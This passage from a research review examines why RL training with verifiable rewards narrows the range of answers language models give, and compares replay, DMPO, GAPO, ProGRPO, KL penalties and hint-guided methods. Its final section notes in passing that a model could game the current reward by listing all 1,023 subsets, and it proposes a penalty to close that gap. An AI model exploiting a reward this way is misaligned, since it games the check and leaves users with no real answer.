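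The accuracy gains are large partly because the comparison runs did badly. In the smallest model, Dr. GRPO ended with an average pass@8 of 0.44 and almost no variety. In its Python runs, only 1.5% of the groups contained both right and wrong answers, and the model learned nothing from the rest. By the end, it gave the same text every time for every problem. Replay gives the model something to learn from even when a group's answers are all right or all wrong. Neither 50% more rollouts nor tuned settings closed the gap for the comparison runs, so replay's advantage is real, but some of it comes from getting a stalled run to learn again.

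When the researchers stored only one solution per problem for replay, the model still got 58% of the gain in variety. It is unclear why one example helps, but different problems may store different kinds of solution, so training on them may keep the model from settling on one pattern. In another experiment, the model found 0.32 more distinct solutions per problem in eight tries when the researchers weighted the stored solutions equally instead of by how often the model had found them. They detected no difference in accuracy.

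The extra variety was useful when the task changed. The researchers removed an option, such as a colour or an ingredient, and checked whether any of four correct answers given before the change was still valid. On graph colouring, Re:Dr had a valid answer left about 20 points more often than Dr. GRPO. On equation solving, where replay had added almost no variety, the difference was 0.1 points.

### Where replay stops helping

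Replay needs a checker that can distinguish one solution from another. On ordinary maths benchmarks, the checker checks only the final answer, so the program can store just one example per problem. Replay still helped Dr. GRPO on these benchmarks. On one competition benchmark, pass@32 was 0.88 for the base model, 0.77 after Dr. GRPO and 0.85 after Dr. GRPO with replay. But MaxRL reached 0.85 without replay, and adding replay made no difference.

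The gains were also small on 21 human-written programming problems, where the share of correct rollouts during training rose by only 1.4 percentage points. In a test of a 7-billion-parameter model with one run per domain, replay raised average pass@8 from 0.45 to 0.79. On the equation-solving problems, MaxRL alone ended up solving none, while Re:Max solved 74% at least once but nearly always in the same way.

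### Other changes to the training signal

A common explanation for collapse is that training minimises the reverse KL divergence rather than the forward one. Suppose that the target gives each of the five subsets a probability of 0.2, and a model always answers {22, 40}. The reverse divergence, KL(model‖target), is log 5, or about 1.6, because it counts only answers that the model gives. The forward divergence, KL(target‖model), is infinite, because the model gives no probability to four answers in the target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li et al., 2026) argues that GRPO implicitly minimises the reverse divergence and so settles on one answer. But this argument assumes a single best answer. In most RLVR, several answers tie for the highest reward, and any mixture of them does equally well on the objective.

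DMPO gives each rollout in a group a target probability that rises with its reward, and penalises the squared difference between that target and the model's relative preference for the rollout. With two right and two wrong answers and typical settings, the targets are about 0.37 for each right answer and 0.13 for each wrong one. Each rollout gets its own target, even if several contain the same solution. Li and colleagues tested DMPO on hard optimisation problems such as finding short routes, where valid solutions differ in quality. Average quality, relative to a standard solver, rose from 40.1% with GRPO to 43.9% with DMPO. They didn't count distinct solutions, so the result shows that DMPO finds better answers, but not whether those answers are more varied.

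Other methods give a bonus to rare or different answers within a group. D'Aliberti and colleagues tested two of them on ModeBench. GAPO, which weights correct rollouts by how rare their solution is in the group, raised pairwise diversity by 0.23 on average over Dr. GRPO, compared with 0.32 for Re:Max. It beat replay on the ingredient-choosing problems, where it gained 0.65. SetPO, which rewards each answer for how much it adds to the range of meanings in the group, gained only 0.07. Neither method can reward a solution that is missing from the current group.

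*Back to Basics* (Li, Goncharova and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProGRPO, which treats low model confidence as a sign that an answer is rare and raises the advantage of such answers. It measures confidence on the least certain fifth of an answer's tokens. The adjustment applies to wrong answers as well as right ones, so ProGRPO relies on the ordinary reward to keep errors down. With Qwen2.5-32B, its average pass@1 on six maths benchmarks was 52.7%, compared with 47.9% for GRPO. Its average pass@32 was 72.2%, compared with 63.1% for GRPO and 62.9% for the base model. As with UCPO, a better pass@K doesn't show that the model kept more solutions.

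A simpler approach is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. D'Aliberti and colleagues tried this at several strengths. On the ingredient problems, the untrained model already had a pairwise diversity of 0.91. After training with the strongest penalty, diversity was 0.93 and accuracy was better than Re:Dr's. On equation solving, the same penalty cut pass@8 to 0.21, compared with 0.82 for Re:Dr. The penalty preserves the original model's variety, so it helps only if that variety was already good.

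*Hint-Guided Diversified Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to outline one to five possible solutions, then choose one and work it through, so the user still gets one answer. The model earns a bonus for outlines that differ from one another, but only if its final answer is right. Trained this way, Qwen3-4B averaged 61.0% on nine benchmarks, compared with 53.8% with GRPO. It also learned from a stronger model's worked examples, which could explain part of the gain.

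### Does the reward cause the failure?

Equal replay trains a model on each stored solution the same amount, while frequency-based replay trains it more on solutions that appear more often. Comparing the two gives the cleanest evidence that reinforcing answers in proportion to how often they appear narrows the range of answers a model gives, because both versions use the same model, problems and storage method. Equal replay preserved more solutions and didn't detectably change accuracy.

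Replay with only one stored solution per problem does not reward variety, yet it achieved more than half of replay's full gain. MaxRL preserved pass@32 on maths without a diversity target. Some of the damage therefore comes from training that stalls or keeps reinforcing easy successes, and better training can repair it even if the checker still scores all correct answers the same.

The single-answer model also gave varied diagnoses when prompted for a list, which shows that single-answer training had not removed the alternatives. This agrees with Hou and Tang's finding that models can produce solutions they rarely give by default. Training with a new reward can make those answers more accurate and easier to get, but part of the failure comes from how people ask.

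These experiments are also limited by model size. Apart from the 32-billion-parameter model trained with ProGRPO, the models had at most 8 billion parameters. The ModeBench runs also did not include written reasoning. A method that restores variety to a small model after near-total collapse may do much less for a large model that keeps some variety without it.

### Training a model to stop at the right point

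None of these methods teaches a model when its list is complete. Puri and colleagues fix the number of answers, K, in advance, so the model never decides when to stop. If a problem has more than K correct answers, the list will be incomplete, and if it has fewer, the model has to add wrong ones. A user could ignore answers the model gives low confidence, but the stated confidences don't show which answers are missing.

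Letting the model choose how many answers to give would require a different reward. The current one doesn't penalize wrong answers, so a model could get the highest possible score, 5, by listing all 1,023 subsets of the puzzle. Subtracting 1 for each wrong answer would fix this, because adding an answer would then raise the expected reward only if the answer was more likely right than wrong. This reward would be easy to calculate on problems like MuSoBench's, where a program has the whole solution set.

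That reward would make the model selective about the answers it adds, and a model that searched further would get a higher reward. The reward still wouldn't indicate to the model whether any solutions remain, because the model can evaluate only the answers it has found.
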